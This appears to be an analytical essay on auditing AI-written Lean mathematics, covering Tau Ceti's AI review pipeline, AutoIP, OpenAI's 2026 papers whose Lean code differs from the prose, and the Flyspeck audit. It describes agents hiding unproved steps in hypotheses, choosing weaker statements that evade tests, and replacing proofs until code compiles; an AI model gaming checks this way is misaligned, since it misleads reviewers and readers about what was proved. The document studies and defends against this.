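### From a roadmap to a merged definition

One roadmap's goals include the Moore–Penrose inverse, which extends the idea of an inverse to maps that don't have one. Suppose T sends each number x to the point (3x, 4x). Most points (u, v) in the plane do not have this form, so T has no ordinary inverse. The Moore–Penrose inverse sends (u, v) to x = (3u + 4v)/25, the number for which (3x, 4x) is closest to (u, v). For other maps, several inputs may give equally close points, and the Moore–Penrose inverse then gives the smallest of those inputs.

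Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI*, report that Tau Ceti merged this definition in October 2026, within a few days of several other results from the same roadmap. Most of the code came from an existing formalization by the company Kitware. A contribution normally goes through these steps:

1. A contributor runs a program called a worker, which gives an agent one task at a time. Maintenance and review come before new mathematics, and the agent avoids roadmap items that others have claimed.
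2. The agent opens a pull request, which can add at most 3,000 lines and cannot depend on another pull request that is still open.
3. Programs compile the code and run Mathlib's linters on the files that changed.
4. AI reviewers compare the code with the rubrics. Their verdicts are "block", "changes requested" or "approval".
5. The agent revises the code or replies to the comments, and can then get another review.
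6. Programs test the change again, check every axiom it depends on and merge it.

Reviewers have separate rubrics for eleven topics, including correctness, generality, naming and attribution. The rubrics include instructions to look for misformalizations, vacuous statements and "pushing around the lump in the carpet", such as when an agent hides an unproved step in a hypothesis.

Tau Ceti's developers have built a system that starts reviews automatically, but it is currently off. Contributors start reviews from the command line instead, using Claude, Codex or both. The review tool ignores contributors' personal settings, so everyone's reviewers get the same instructions.

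For the Moore–Penrose inverse, an auditor can rely on something better than an approval. Tau Ceti has a proof that B is the Moore–Penrose inverse of T exactly when it satisfies four equations, which are also in textbooks:

TBT = T,  BTB = B,  (TB)* = TB,  (BT)* = BT

For real matrices, the star means the transpose. All four equations are necessary. The map that sends (u, v) to u/3 also undoes T and satisfies every equation except the third, but its output doesn't depend on v.

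The definition is correct but too narrow for some users. Clason and colleagues work on inverse problems, which involve reconstructing a cause from measurements, such as an image from a CT scan. Their maps act on infinite-dimensional spaces, where the inverse may exist for only some inputs. Tau Ceti's version is a linear map with a value for every input, so they had to write their own definition for AutoIP, an AI-written library of about 22,000 lines.

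### Can later theorems establish trust?

Tau Ceti's developers call AI-written definitions "a priori, untrustworthy" and do not expect an initial review to make them trustworthy. They argue that mathematicians trust a result only after others have proved more theorems from it and connected it to other subjects. This can happen quickly in a large library. The developers are also working on tools to help people audit long definition chains.

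Tau Ceti's definitions have many later theorems about them. In Asher and Pellegrino's census, the median definition has five, compared with two in Mathlib. Only 30% have fewer than three, compared with 57% of Mathlib's. But most of these theorems are in the library itself, where AI agents write both the definitions and the theorems. In early August 2026, Reservoir's *TauCeti* page listed only two packages that depended on the library.

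How well a later theorem tests a definition depends on who chose the theorem's statement. Suppose an agent forgot the third equation when defining the Moore–Penrose inverse, so that the map (u, v) ↦ u/3 qualified. The agent could still prove that the inverse solves Tx = y whenever a solution exists. If the roadmap also required a proof that the inverse brings Tx as close as possible to y when no solution exists, the agent would get stuck. For y = (0, 25), the wrong map gives x = 0, which leaves Tx at a distance of 25 from y, while the correct answer, x = 4, leaves it at a distance of 15.

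An agent that could choose its own statement might add the hypothesis that a solution exists. The theorem would then be true, and later agents could repeat the hypothesis without anyone noticing the missing equation. Roadmaps should therefore include theorems, written in Lean if possible, that would be false if a definition were wrong, and agents should not be able to change these theorems.

The limit on pull requests adds to the problem because a long development has to enter Tau Ceti in pieces, and each piece has to merge before the next can build on it. Reviewers therefore often have to judge a definition when the theorems that would test it don't exist yet.

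AutoIP had two problems that later work did not expose. The first was its original definition of the Moore–Penrose inverse, which returned 0 wherever the inverse does not exist. The definition did not make the inverse a linear map, so agents proved linearity in separate lemmas. Every later use needed a hypothesis that the input was valid, and agents had to derive the same facts again. An AI reviewer had accepted the definition. The definition led to no false theorems, but replacing it took several hours of agent computation.

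The other was a theorem from a standard textbook, which is also in Clason's own lecture notes. In an inverse problem, we want to recover x from a noisy measurement of Tx. The theorem states that a method converges to the right answer as the noise disappears if its error satisfies a certain bound. One case of the bound is:

error ≤ c · √(δρ)

Here δ limits the noise, ρ limits the size of x in a certain sense, and c is a constant. The bound must hold with the same c for every positive ρ. If x = 0, we can make ρ as small as we like, so the error must be exactly 0. The method therefore has to return 0 whenever the measurement is only noise within the limit δ. Tikhonov regularization, a standard method, can't do this unless T sends everything to 0, so the theorem is true but doesn't apply to Tikhonov regularization in any real problem.

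Clason's notes used the theorem to prove that Tikhonov regularization converges. AutoIP's agents had those arguments to work from but found correct proofs that did not use the theorem. The later results therefore gave no evidence about the theorem, although a reader of the notes would have assumed that those results depended on it.

A simple test found the problem. For every statement, a program sets two tasks: give an example where the hypotheses hold, and give one where they fail. An agent completed the first task for this theorem by taking T to be 0 on a trivial space, which alarmed nobody. When the team later banned trivial examples, this was the only task for which T remained 0. An AI reviewer worked out why, and the team removed the theorem.

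### When the author and the reviewer make the same mistake

An AI author and an AI reviewer may share misconceptions. In Ilin's project on charged particles, for example, an agent misread `⊤`. A reviewer that misread it the same way would approve the code even after reading it carefully.

A second reviewer helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of the errors. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. But if the second reviewer misses half of the errors that the first one missed, 10% will get through. Similarly, a reviewer helps less if it tends to miss the kinds of errors the author makes. For Tau Ceti, we need to know how often reviewers miss the errors that agents actually make. Experiments with planted errors may overstate how well reviewers do, since a planted error need not come from a misconception the reviewer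 shares.

Clason and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to review the AutoIP library using slightly adapted versions of Tau Ceti's code-quality rubrics. It raised about 300 objections. Claude Opus 5, which had written the code, accepted slightly more than half and rejected the rest. Another session of Claude Opus 5 then reviewed the revised code with the same rubrics and raised over 450 new objections.

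Claude criticized its own code, so a reviewer can be useful without being a different model. But these rubrics covered things like naming, documentation and generality, and nobody reports how many of the new objections were right. The experience suggests that an agent can't just keep revising until reviewers have no more objections.

AI reviews of meaning were more consistent. Claude Opus 5 judged that 17 of AutoIP's 224 definitions and results did not match the text. After the team reorganized the library to give each statement its own file, Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed it three times and found one mismatch in total. Clason and colleagues partly credit the reorganization, though the newer model may also have helped. Three reviews by one model are weaker evidence than three independent reviews, because the model could make the same mistake every time.

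Dycke and Gurevych (2026) give another reason for caution in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, although they studied ordinary papers, not Lean code.

Using different models to write and review definitions is a sensible precaution. Codex found two serious errors in Claude's draft definition of a reductive group, although the next draft was wrong too.

Adversarial rubrics are good for catching carelessness, but they help less when the reviewer doesn't know that something is wrong. A model won't learn what `⊤` means from a general instruction to look for misformalizations, but it might from a list of Mathlib's surprising conventions, which people could add to whenever someone found a new misunderstanding.

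Roadmaps are useful because people review them, but an agent still has to translate their prose into Lean. A program that generates tests is more independent because it doesn't rely on a model's interpretation. AutoIP used a program without AI to set the tasks, but the agents' first answer for the convergence theorem was still useless.

Repeated reviews also need a rule for combining the verdicts. Suppose a reviewer catches a certain error nine times out of ten. If an agent gets five independent reviews without fixing the error, there is a 41% chance that at least one will miss it. An approval should therefore not cancel an earlier objection about meaning unless someone has answered that objection.

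Tau Ceti keeps an archive of reviews for evaluation, and its developers plan to have people and AI judges compare the quality of reviews in A/B tests. They describe the comparison systems as prototypes and give no results. They also don't report how many misformalizations people have found after merging, so there is no error rate to compare with the 22% in AnnalsChallenge.

### AutoIP, where people read only the statements

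Clason and colleagues propose a compromise between Mathlib and Tau Ceti in which people check that the formal statements mean what they should, but nobody has to read the proofs.

AutoIP's definitions and theorems appear in an ordinary mathematical document. Each one has a Lean file containing only its formal version, so a reviewer can compare the two. The library records whether a person or an agent made the comparison. The record expires if either version or anything it depends on changes, but not if only a proof changes. If a reviewer finds a mismatch, the objection stands until someone changes the text, even if a later review approves it.

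Tau Ceti generally hides the internal details of a definition from other files. Those files can use only a short list of the definition's proven properties, much as an auditor can understand the Moore–Penrose inverse from its four equations. This prevents later proofs from relying on accidental details of the definition.

People reading these statements still need to know Mathlib's conventions. One lemma states that if a subspace U has finite dimension and a subspace V has larger dimension, then V contains a nonzero vector perpendicular to everything in U. The first Lean version used `finrank`, which gives the dimension as a natural number and returns 0 if it is infinite. If U is a line and V is infinite-dimensional, for example, the hypothesis becomes 1 < 0. The lemma therefore never applied when V was infinite-dimensional. The corrected version uses `rank`, which can represent infinite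 dimensions.

Clason and colleagues compare their method with one by Scott Armstrong, in which agents must trace every hypothesis to the source or get the author's approval for it. Neither method catches everything:

| Fault | Trace hypotheses to the source | Test whether hypotheses can hold and fail |
|---|---|---|
| An unnecessary hypothesis that something satisfies | Caught | Missed |
| The textbook theorem that excludes Tikhonov regularization | Missed | Caught, after a ban on trivial examples |
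| The lemma that uses `finrank` | Missed | Missed |

Armstrong also asks authors to approve the main statements before agents start on the proofs, and then freezes those statements. Clason and colleagues reviewed their statements afterwards, which saved them from reading ones that agents later discarded but also let the awkward Moore–Penrose definition spread. Approving definitions first seems better for a shared library, because many other files may soon depend on them.

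Even for AutoIP, human reading is the bottleneck. AI agents have checked every definition and result, but by November 2026 the team had read only 22 of the 51 definitions and 25 of the 73 theorems. Those 22 include every definition that constructs a new object, which is a sensible place to start. Tau Ceti has about 290 times as many lines, so people could not check all of it. They could, however, check the chain of definitions behind a theorem that matters to them.

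### Palomar and Lean Pool

Palomar, another Lean FRO project, is a public registry of results that Lean has checked. It helps readers find out what a theorem's statement depends on. For each result, it publishes the exact statement, the libraries the result uses and the review comments.

Submitters put the statement in a file of at most 1,000 lines, separate from the proof. Comparator checks that the proof matches the statement. The statement may use Mathlib, Tau Ceti and CSLib, a computer science library, but Palomar prominently flags any use of Tau Ceti or CSLib because readers then have more code to trust. Ilin says automated reviewers also assess whether the statement is faithful to its source.

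The 1,000-line limit keeps the file readable but does not limit the length of the definition chain. A very short file could state the classification of finite simple groups by importing its definitions from Tau Ceti. The flag is therefore useful, but it would be more informative if Palomar also showed the chain's length and which definitions people had checked.

Lean Pool, the archive that Ilin describes, keeps projects mostly separate. In September 2026 it had 211 completed projects: 70 written by people, 102 by AI, and 39 mixed. A wrong definition in one project usually can't affect the others, whereas one in Tau Ceti could affect anything that later agents build on it. However, separate projects can define the same concept in incompatible ways. Each project has a card with an informal version of its main results, which an auditor can compare with the Lean code.

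AI review can also become expensive. Ilin estimates that an early review for Lean Pool typically cost $0.20. The median for six newer reviews was equivalent to $89.03 at standard prices. The two figures are based on different billing methods, and the newer one does not represent cash payments. Lean Pool later redesigned the review service and then paused it.

### The case against formalizing everything quickly

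*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports using AI to formalize nearly all of mathematics, but argues that doing it carelessly could cause lasting damage. Formalizing a theorem that nobody seriously doubts adds little assurance that it is correct, so the formalization is valuable mainly if people use it to understand the subject or prove something new.

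One example Avigad and colleagues give is Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in higher dimensions. In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. produced an AI formalization of it while another team was already working on one. That team found that cleaning up the AI's code was not worth the effort, so they discarded it and continued their own version, still with help from AI. Avigad and colleagues also doubt that Anthropic's code for Fermat's Last Theorem will have much lasting value.

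They also argue that a bad formalization of known mathematics is worse than none, because it could discourage good research and disrupt the norms researchers rely on, and a large failure could make it difficult to try again.

The examples are better evidence of waste than of lasting harm. The sphere-packing team carried on with its own version, and Buzzard is continuing his project on Fermat's Last Theorem. In the February discussion that Buzzard started, Chris Birkbeck described a more plausible way for harm to occur. If an AI library already has a result, people may not bother to write a better version, or may not get credit for writing one.

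Tau Ceti's developers promise to remove material that conflicts with a student's project if the project requires that no other formalization exist. They also promise to keep recent research out of their roadmaps if someone credibly plans to formalize it. But they do not intend to wait for people to formalize standard graduate material, because they think a merely reusable version shouldn't stop anyone from writing a better one.

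Commelin and Morrison co-wrote the essay with five others, although they had earlier drafted the plan for merely-true, which would have accepted any code that compiled. Tau Ceti's rubrics on reuse, generality and design are much closer to what the essay recommends than that plan was. Still, if Tau Ceti has a wrong definition under a familiar name, mathematicians may assume that the work is done, and the people best able to notice the mistake may never look at the definition.

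## OpenAI's 2026 releases, where the Lean code and the paper differ

Lean code can have correct definitions and a valid proof and still not support the paper it accompanies. In autumn 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written papers, many with Lean code, and readers found three kinds of mismatch. Some of the code does not cover the paper's main theorem, and some proves it by a different argument from the written one. In one case, the code may prove something weaker than what OpenAI announced.

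### 722 papers, about 45% with Lean code

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model. The blogger thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and used an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution.

OpenAI later withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, but this is only weak evidence that the code made a difference. More than half of all the papers had no Lean code, so three papers chosen at random would all lack it about one time in six. The chance is higher if the three shared a mistake.

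In the Xena Project post, Buzzard says that around 45% of the papers, or about 325, have Lean code. He then refers to 290 theorems with Lean code and does not explain the difference. The first figure probably counts papers and the second theorems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that the papers form 372 families, and that one family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. If two papers prove the same theorem in different ways, one piece of Lean code could go with both. The two figures could also date from different days, because OpenAI planned to keep adding code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of part of the release, can't be used to check either explanation because it marks Lean code by family and not by paper.

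Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems, the Lean code does not even include the statement of the paper's main theorem. That is 13%, or 12% if the total is 325.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI claims only to have formalizations of "many of the proofs" and promises more as it obtains them. It also warns in the repository's description that some of the results without Lean code could have problems. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published before some formalizations were complete and included whatever it had. A reader who sees Lean code next to a paper may wrongly assume that Lean has checked the theorem in the title.

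### Paper 194 and Lech's conjecture

Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, in every dimension and characteristic. The multiplicity of a local ring is a whole number that measures how far a shape is from being smooth near a point. A smooth point of a curve has multiplicity 1, and a point where the curve crosses itself has multiplicity 2. Lech conjectured that if a map from a local ring R to a local ring S is flat, which roughly means that S varies over R without sudden jumps, then the multiplicity of R is at most that of S.

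The main theorem in the accompanying Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers this an impressive achievement in itself, but it is not Lech's conjecture. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, gives a more familiar example of a similar gap. A Lean proof for the even numbers from 4 to 100 would be valid, and its theorem would follow from the conjecture, but it would not prove the conjecture.

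The Lean file is in a folder of challenge files for comparator, the tool that checks a proof against a trusted statement. Comparator would not detect this mismatch, because the trusted statement is itself the corollary. A reader has to open the challenge file and compare its theorem, including every hypothesis, with the one in the paper's introduction. If the file contains only a corollary, the rest of the paper needs the same review as a paper with no code.

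Paper 194 may not be unusual. A Mathstodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes the code for the release's paper on the homotopy hypothesis also omits the main theorem. Buzzard expects most of the code to pass the tests he recommends, but by mid-November nobody had run them systematically on the whole release.

### Two proofs of the Navier–Stokes theorem

A month before the 722 papers, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof that it can, along with a Lean formalization. The formalization and its verification took 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

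In this case the Lean code does prove the main theorem. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante that community members had checked the code with proof checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*).

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean code with the written proof and found that the two differ. They argue that the Lean code can't be used to confirm the written proof, but they make no claim about whether that proof is correct.

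They illustrate this with the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although p(0) = 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, but it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, but the written argument was still wrong.

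OpenAI's process may have worked in a similar way. An AI system that revises its Lean code until the code compiles has a reason to repair or replace any step that it can't get Lean to accept. The process doesn't require it to correct the paper too.

### Four derivatives or five

One of the two mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues describe is in Lemma 8.6 of the Navier–Stokes paper. The lemma concerns a smooth function F with average value 0 on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. The task is to find a function φ, also with average value 0, whose rate of change in the direction (√2 − 1, 1) is F. This solution is written N⁻¹F.

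The lemma bounds the size of the solution. Let ‖G‖ᵣ be the largest absolute value reached by G or any of its derivatives up to order r. The paper and the Lean code have these bounds, where C and K are constants that may depend on m:

| Source | Bound |
|---|---|
| Paper | ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ |
| Lean code | ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ |

The Lean bound is weaker because it allows the solution to be as large as a higher derivative of F, and higher derivatives can be much larger than lower ones. If F is a wave that repeats 100 times across the square, each derivative is about 600 times as large as the one before.

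The paper's argument for needing four extra derivatives runs as follows:

1. Write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). If the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are bounded, wave k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4).
2. To find φ, divide each wave by a constant times (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This number is never 0, because √2 is irrational and F has no wave with k = (0, 0). But it can be small. It is about 0.07 for k = (5, −2) and has size about 0.03 for k = (12, −5). In general, dividing by it makes a wave larger by at most a constant times 1 + |k|.
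3. Take m derivatives of φ, which makes wave k larger by at most a constant times (1 + |k|)ᵐ.
4. The result has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻³. The number of pairs k at a distance of about r from (0, 0) is roughly proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r · r⁻³, or 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite.

With three extra derivatives, the last sum would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, so this argument needs four. The Lean proof uses five, so it gets a sum like 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, which is also finite.

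The paper's bound is therefore correct, and the Lean code proves a weaker one by a slightly less efficient version of much the same argument. The later steps of the Lean proof evidently work with the weaker bound, but a mathematician who wanted to use the four-derivative bound in another paper could not cite the Lean code for it.

The other mismatch is more substantial and concerns a bound on the effect of pressure, which both proofs use to show that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The written bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities in a certain region. The Lean bound also depends on how rapidly that difference changes from place to place, so neither bound obviously implies the other. The paper's argument cites a theorem from the literature about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof instead uses an inequality involving an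 additional derivative.

Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the researchers noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI has confirmed it. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

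These positions are compatible. The pressure bound fits OpenAI's explanation well, and Lemma 8.6 looks more like a small change made during translation. But if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only one, and mathematicians are trying to learn from the other. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof. The paper is 166 pages long, and a reader who gets stuck on a step can't assume the step is correct just because the theorem is true.

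Before relying on a particular lemma, a reader should compare its hypotheses and conclusion with those of its Lean counterpart. Checking that the final Lean proof uses this counterpart also helps, because Bastounis and colleagues found a related pressure estimate in the code that did not seem to contribute to the main theorem. If the lemma has no exact counterpart, someone has to check the written proof in the usual way.

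AI can help compare the Lean code with the paper. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about Lemma 8.6, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes. They had told it which lemma to examine and that they suspected a mistranslation, so this doesn't show how many mismatches it would find in the whole paper without those hints.

Authors can also disclose the differences themselves. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), a paper on a related set of equations, has a written proof and a Lean proof of its main theorem. It states that the Lean proof follows the written one at some steps, differs at others, and does not check the written proof. A list of those steps would be better still, and a good model for it is the MIP∗ = RE team's blueprint, which links each claim in a paper to its Lean version.

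### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that faithful translation into Lean is, informally speaking, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

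Their argument starts from an imaginary textbook. Its author lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in a certain number of variables, picks one of them, p, and defines n* as the smallest natural number n for which this equation has no solution in natural numbers:

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

The author then sets r = 1/(n* + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This identity holds for every number r, but r is defined here only if n* exists. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, n* doesn't exist, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n.

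A careless translation would still compile, because `sInf`, Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, returns 0 if the set is empty. Then n* would be 0 and r would be 1, and Lean would confirm that 4 = 1 + 2 + 1. Bastounis and colleagues count this as a mistranslation because the textbook's number does not exist.

A translator that never makes this mistake has to determine whether n* exists, which is harder than the halting problem. Suppose we had a device that could tell us whether any given program stops. For any particular n, we could use it to find out whether the equation has a solution. But if the equation had a solution for every n, we would keep moving on to the next n and might never learn that n* does not exist. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method of using the device works in every case either, provided the equation has at least nine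 unknowns besides n.

They then add more layers of "for every number" and "there is a number" to the definition of n*. Each layer makes the question harder, and no fixed level of difficulty covers all the resulting questions. This is what they mean by "harder than any computational problem".

The theorem is sound, but it applies only to a translator that handles every text in an infinite family without error, either translating it faithfully or reporting that no faithful translation is possible. The conclusion doesn't follow if any of these requirements is relaxed.

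For example, a translator could refuse to define n* until it had a proof that n* exists. It would sometimes search forever or give up, but it would never invent a value. It could also make the textbook's assumption explicit and translate the remark as "if n* exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1". A translator can state a claim in Lean even if nobody knows whether it is true, as with the open problems in Formal Conjectures. Whether this version is faithful depends on whether we think the author was asserting that n* exists or only assuming it, but a reader can see the assumption either way.

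We also can't infer from a worst-case result how often a translator will fail on ordinary texts. Programmers regularly prove that particular programs stop, despite Turing's theorem, because they write programs for which this is possible. Mathematicians who define "the smallest number such that…" normally first show that such a number exists, so the translator can translate that argument too. The theorem applies equally to people who follow any fixed procedure, yet nobody concludes from it that people can't translate textbooks.

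Measured error rates, such as the 11 faulty statements among the 50 from the *Annals*, are more informative for an auditor, and so are failures in practice. Bastounis and colleagues describe a serious one. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Jack McCarthy examined one book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalized, and could not find a single accurate one. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry code and found that the only results it proved were those already in Mathlib. Meta had used AI to check whether the translations were faithful, but this did not prevent the errors. McCarthy and Nugent commented on only parts of the library, so their findings don't give an error rate for all 26 books.

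The textbook example suggests that when a definition refers to "the" smallest number, limit or solution, an auditor should look for a proof that such an object exists. If there is no such proof, Lean may be using a conventional value.

### Yang–Mills and the meaning of "exists"

The public description of a theorem can also be too broad even when the Lean code agrees with the paper. For Navier–Stokes, the difference is small. The official problem description lists four statements, and OpenAI proved the two that allow an outside force to act on the fluid. The code's documentation, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, states this clearly. The Next Web describes the result as a fluid at rest that develops a singularity. A fluid at rest stays at rest if no force acts on it, so a reader who overlooked the force would misunderstand the theorem. OpenAI's claim to have solved the problem is still accurate,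 because a proof of either statement counts as a solution under the official rules.

The dispute over Yang–Mills theory is more serious. This theory underlies physicists' description of the forces that hold atomic nuclei together. Physicists have used it successfully for decades, but nobody had shown that it exists as a precise mathematical object. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof that it exists and has a "mass gap", meaning that every state other than empty space has at least some fixed positive energy.

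On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence part. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* reported that OpenAI had results towards proving that several quantum field theories exist, including quantum chromodynamics (the theory of quarks), and that Lean had confirmed the company's findings. But OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. According to the Hindustan Times, the committee said publicly that before releasing the proof they "would like to be convinced that it is correct".

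In November the committee released the Lean code with a validation and an assessment. It kept the original 1,147-page written proof private and planned to work through it and explain the argument. Other groups soon began using AI agents to write explanations directly from the code. Nobody outside the committee can yet compare the code with the written proof, which Bastounis and colleagues were able to do for Navier–Stokes.

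Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected that the code does not prove the existence part of the Clay problem. The released theorem concerns pure Yang–Mills theory, which has force fields but no quarks, and Woit says that it establishes existence only through compactness. In a compactness argument, mathematicians construct a sequence of approximations to the theory and show that some of them must approach a limit, but the limit may not have the properties they want. For example, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are all positive, but their limit is 0. Similarly, a sequence of theories with interacting particles could have a limit in which nothing interacts.

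Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, who wrote the official description of the problem, anticipated this. They do not count existence by compactness as a solution to the existence part unless other arguments establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the standard axioms of quantum field theory. Woit says that OpenAI has not established the mass gap or anything comparable, and that calling the result part of the Clay problem was therefore extremely misleading.

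If Woit is right about what the code proves, the objection is sound, because Jaffe and Witten's wording is almost unambiguous. The theorem could still be new and useful. The committee's validation does not refute the objection, since the code can be a valid proof of a theorem other than the one the Clay Institute asks for.

A reader can check such an announcement by listing everything the official wording of the problem requires and looking for each item in the conclusion of the Lean theorem. For Yang–Mills, the list includes the axioms, a proof that the theory is not trivial, and the mass gap. The announcement also made claims beyond pure Yang–Mills theory, about quantum chromodynamics and extensions of the Standard Model of particle physics, but the committee's first release contained no code for those claims.

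## When the author of a definition may want to mislead

Haste or misunderstanding could explain every wrong definition described so far. But an author could also deliberately choose one that reviewers are likely to miss, for example to earn a payment or announce a famous result. An auditor who allows for this can't dismiss an error just because it is unlikely to happen by chance.

### The Flyspeck audit

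The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%. Thomas Hales completed a proof in 1998, with about 300 pages of text and 40,000 lines of computer code. After five years, the referees had found no error but said they were only 99% certain of the proof. So in 2003 Hales started Flyspeck, a project to check the proof by computer. It finished in 2014, after about 20 person-years of work.

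Adams (2016), in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, pointed out that large formal proofs like this one had received little or no independent scrutiny. Anyone could download Flyspeck's files and run them, but an auditor also has to check several other things:

- The files really do prove the final theorem.
- The formal statement, and every definition it depends on, has the intended meaning.
- Any added axioms are consistent with the rest of the logic.
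- The proof assistant makes only valid inferences.
- The statement on the screen is the one the program has stored.
- Parts proved separately use the same definitions and fit together.

Adams argues that the auditor should assume malicious intent. Hales had divided the main text into about 700 lemmas and paid a cash bounty for each proof. A contributor might cheat for money or recognition, and a manager might cheat to meet a deadline. An obscure bug may be very unlikely to affect an honest proof, but someone who knows about it can exploit it.

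Flyspeck did have one useful protection, because the project agreed on each lemma's statement in advance. A contributor could write almost any code in the proof but could not choose an easier lemma to prove.

Adams audited only the main text. The files ran in about 3.5 hours. Adams then exported the proof steps and replayed them in two other programs: a reduced version of the original proof assistant, and HOL Zero, a small proof assistant designed to be easy to trust. Both displayed the same final theorem and no extra axioms.

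Next, Adams read the formal version of the conjecture. It concerns spheres of radius 1 and states that for every packing there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1:

number of centres within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + c · r²

A sphere of radius r has r³ times the volume of a sphere of radius 1, so dividing the number of centres by r³ gives the fraction of the large sphere that the small ones fill. Dividing the right side by r³ gives π/√18 + c/r, and c/r shrinks to 0 as r grows. (A few small spheres stick out at the edge, but they make no difference in the limit.)

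The definition of `packing` requires any two centres to be at least 2 apart, so that the spheres don't overlap. If someone had written 3 instead, spheres of radius 1.5 around the same centres would not overlap either. A sphere of radius 1 has 8/27 the volume of one of these, so the original spheres could never fill more than about 30% of space, and the "Kepler conjecture" would have a very short proof.

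Adams read only these two definitions and left others, such as distance and the number of elements in a set, for a full audit. Adams also did not review the theorem's assumptions, which stood for parts of the proof done elsewhere. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges that Adams was not independent, and Adams is one of its 22 authors. The audit showed that the method was practical, but Flyspeck still needed an outside auditor.

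In the Lean community thread *Flyspecking Flyspeck*, Chow (2025) asked whether Lean could export a proof for separate checking in this way. Lean can, and the checks of the Riemann hypothesis proof relied on such an export. Chow also noted that a second checker might not be fully independent, because it could use the same software for arithmetic on large numbers. Adams warns that two programs offer less protection if one team wrote both or if they share important code.

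### Reading the stored statement

A proof assistant can check a proof without anyone knowing what the theorem says. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, therefore separated two questions, "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?" A machine can answer the first, but a person has to answer the second because it involves comparing a formal statement with an informal idea. That person can skip the proof and read only the assumptions, the statement and the definitions it depends on, but has to trust the program that displays them.

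That trust can be misplaced. According to Adams, the four main proof assistants for mathematics at the time could all display formulas ambiguously, and Wiedijk's *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012) gave examples. In a mailing-list post, Kubota summarizes the property Wiedijk wanted as a system's ability to correctly read back the formulas it has printed. This requirement is sensible but not sufficient, because a program that printed "true" as "false" and read "false" as "true" would satisfy it.

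Comparator avoids much of this problem, because an auditor can read the trusted file instead of relying on the author's code to display the theorem. But if the statement uses the author's own definitions, the auditor still has to find and read them.

### The false Collatz disproof

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

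On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with help from AI. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it because of two unrelated faults, one in each checker. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan reported the fault in Lean on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day. The fault in nanoda had already been fixed the week before.

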